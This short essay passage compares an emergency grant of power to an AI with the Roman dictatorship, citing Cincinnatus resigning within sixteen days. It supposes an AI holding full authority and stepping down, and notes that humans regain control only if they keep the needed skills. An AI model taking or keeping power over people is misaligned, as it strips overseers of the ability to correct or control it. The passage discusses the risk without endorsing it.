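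Even in an emergency, people may need to hand over power only temporarily. The Romans could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis and resigned within sixteen days. Rost points out that this system worked while a dictator's advantage was limited and other Romans could hold him to his term. A caring AI might step down just as willingly, but people could take over only if some of them still knew how to do its work.
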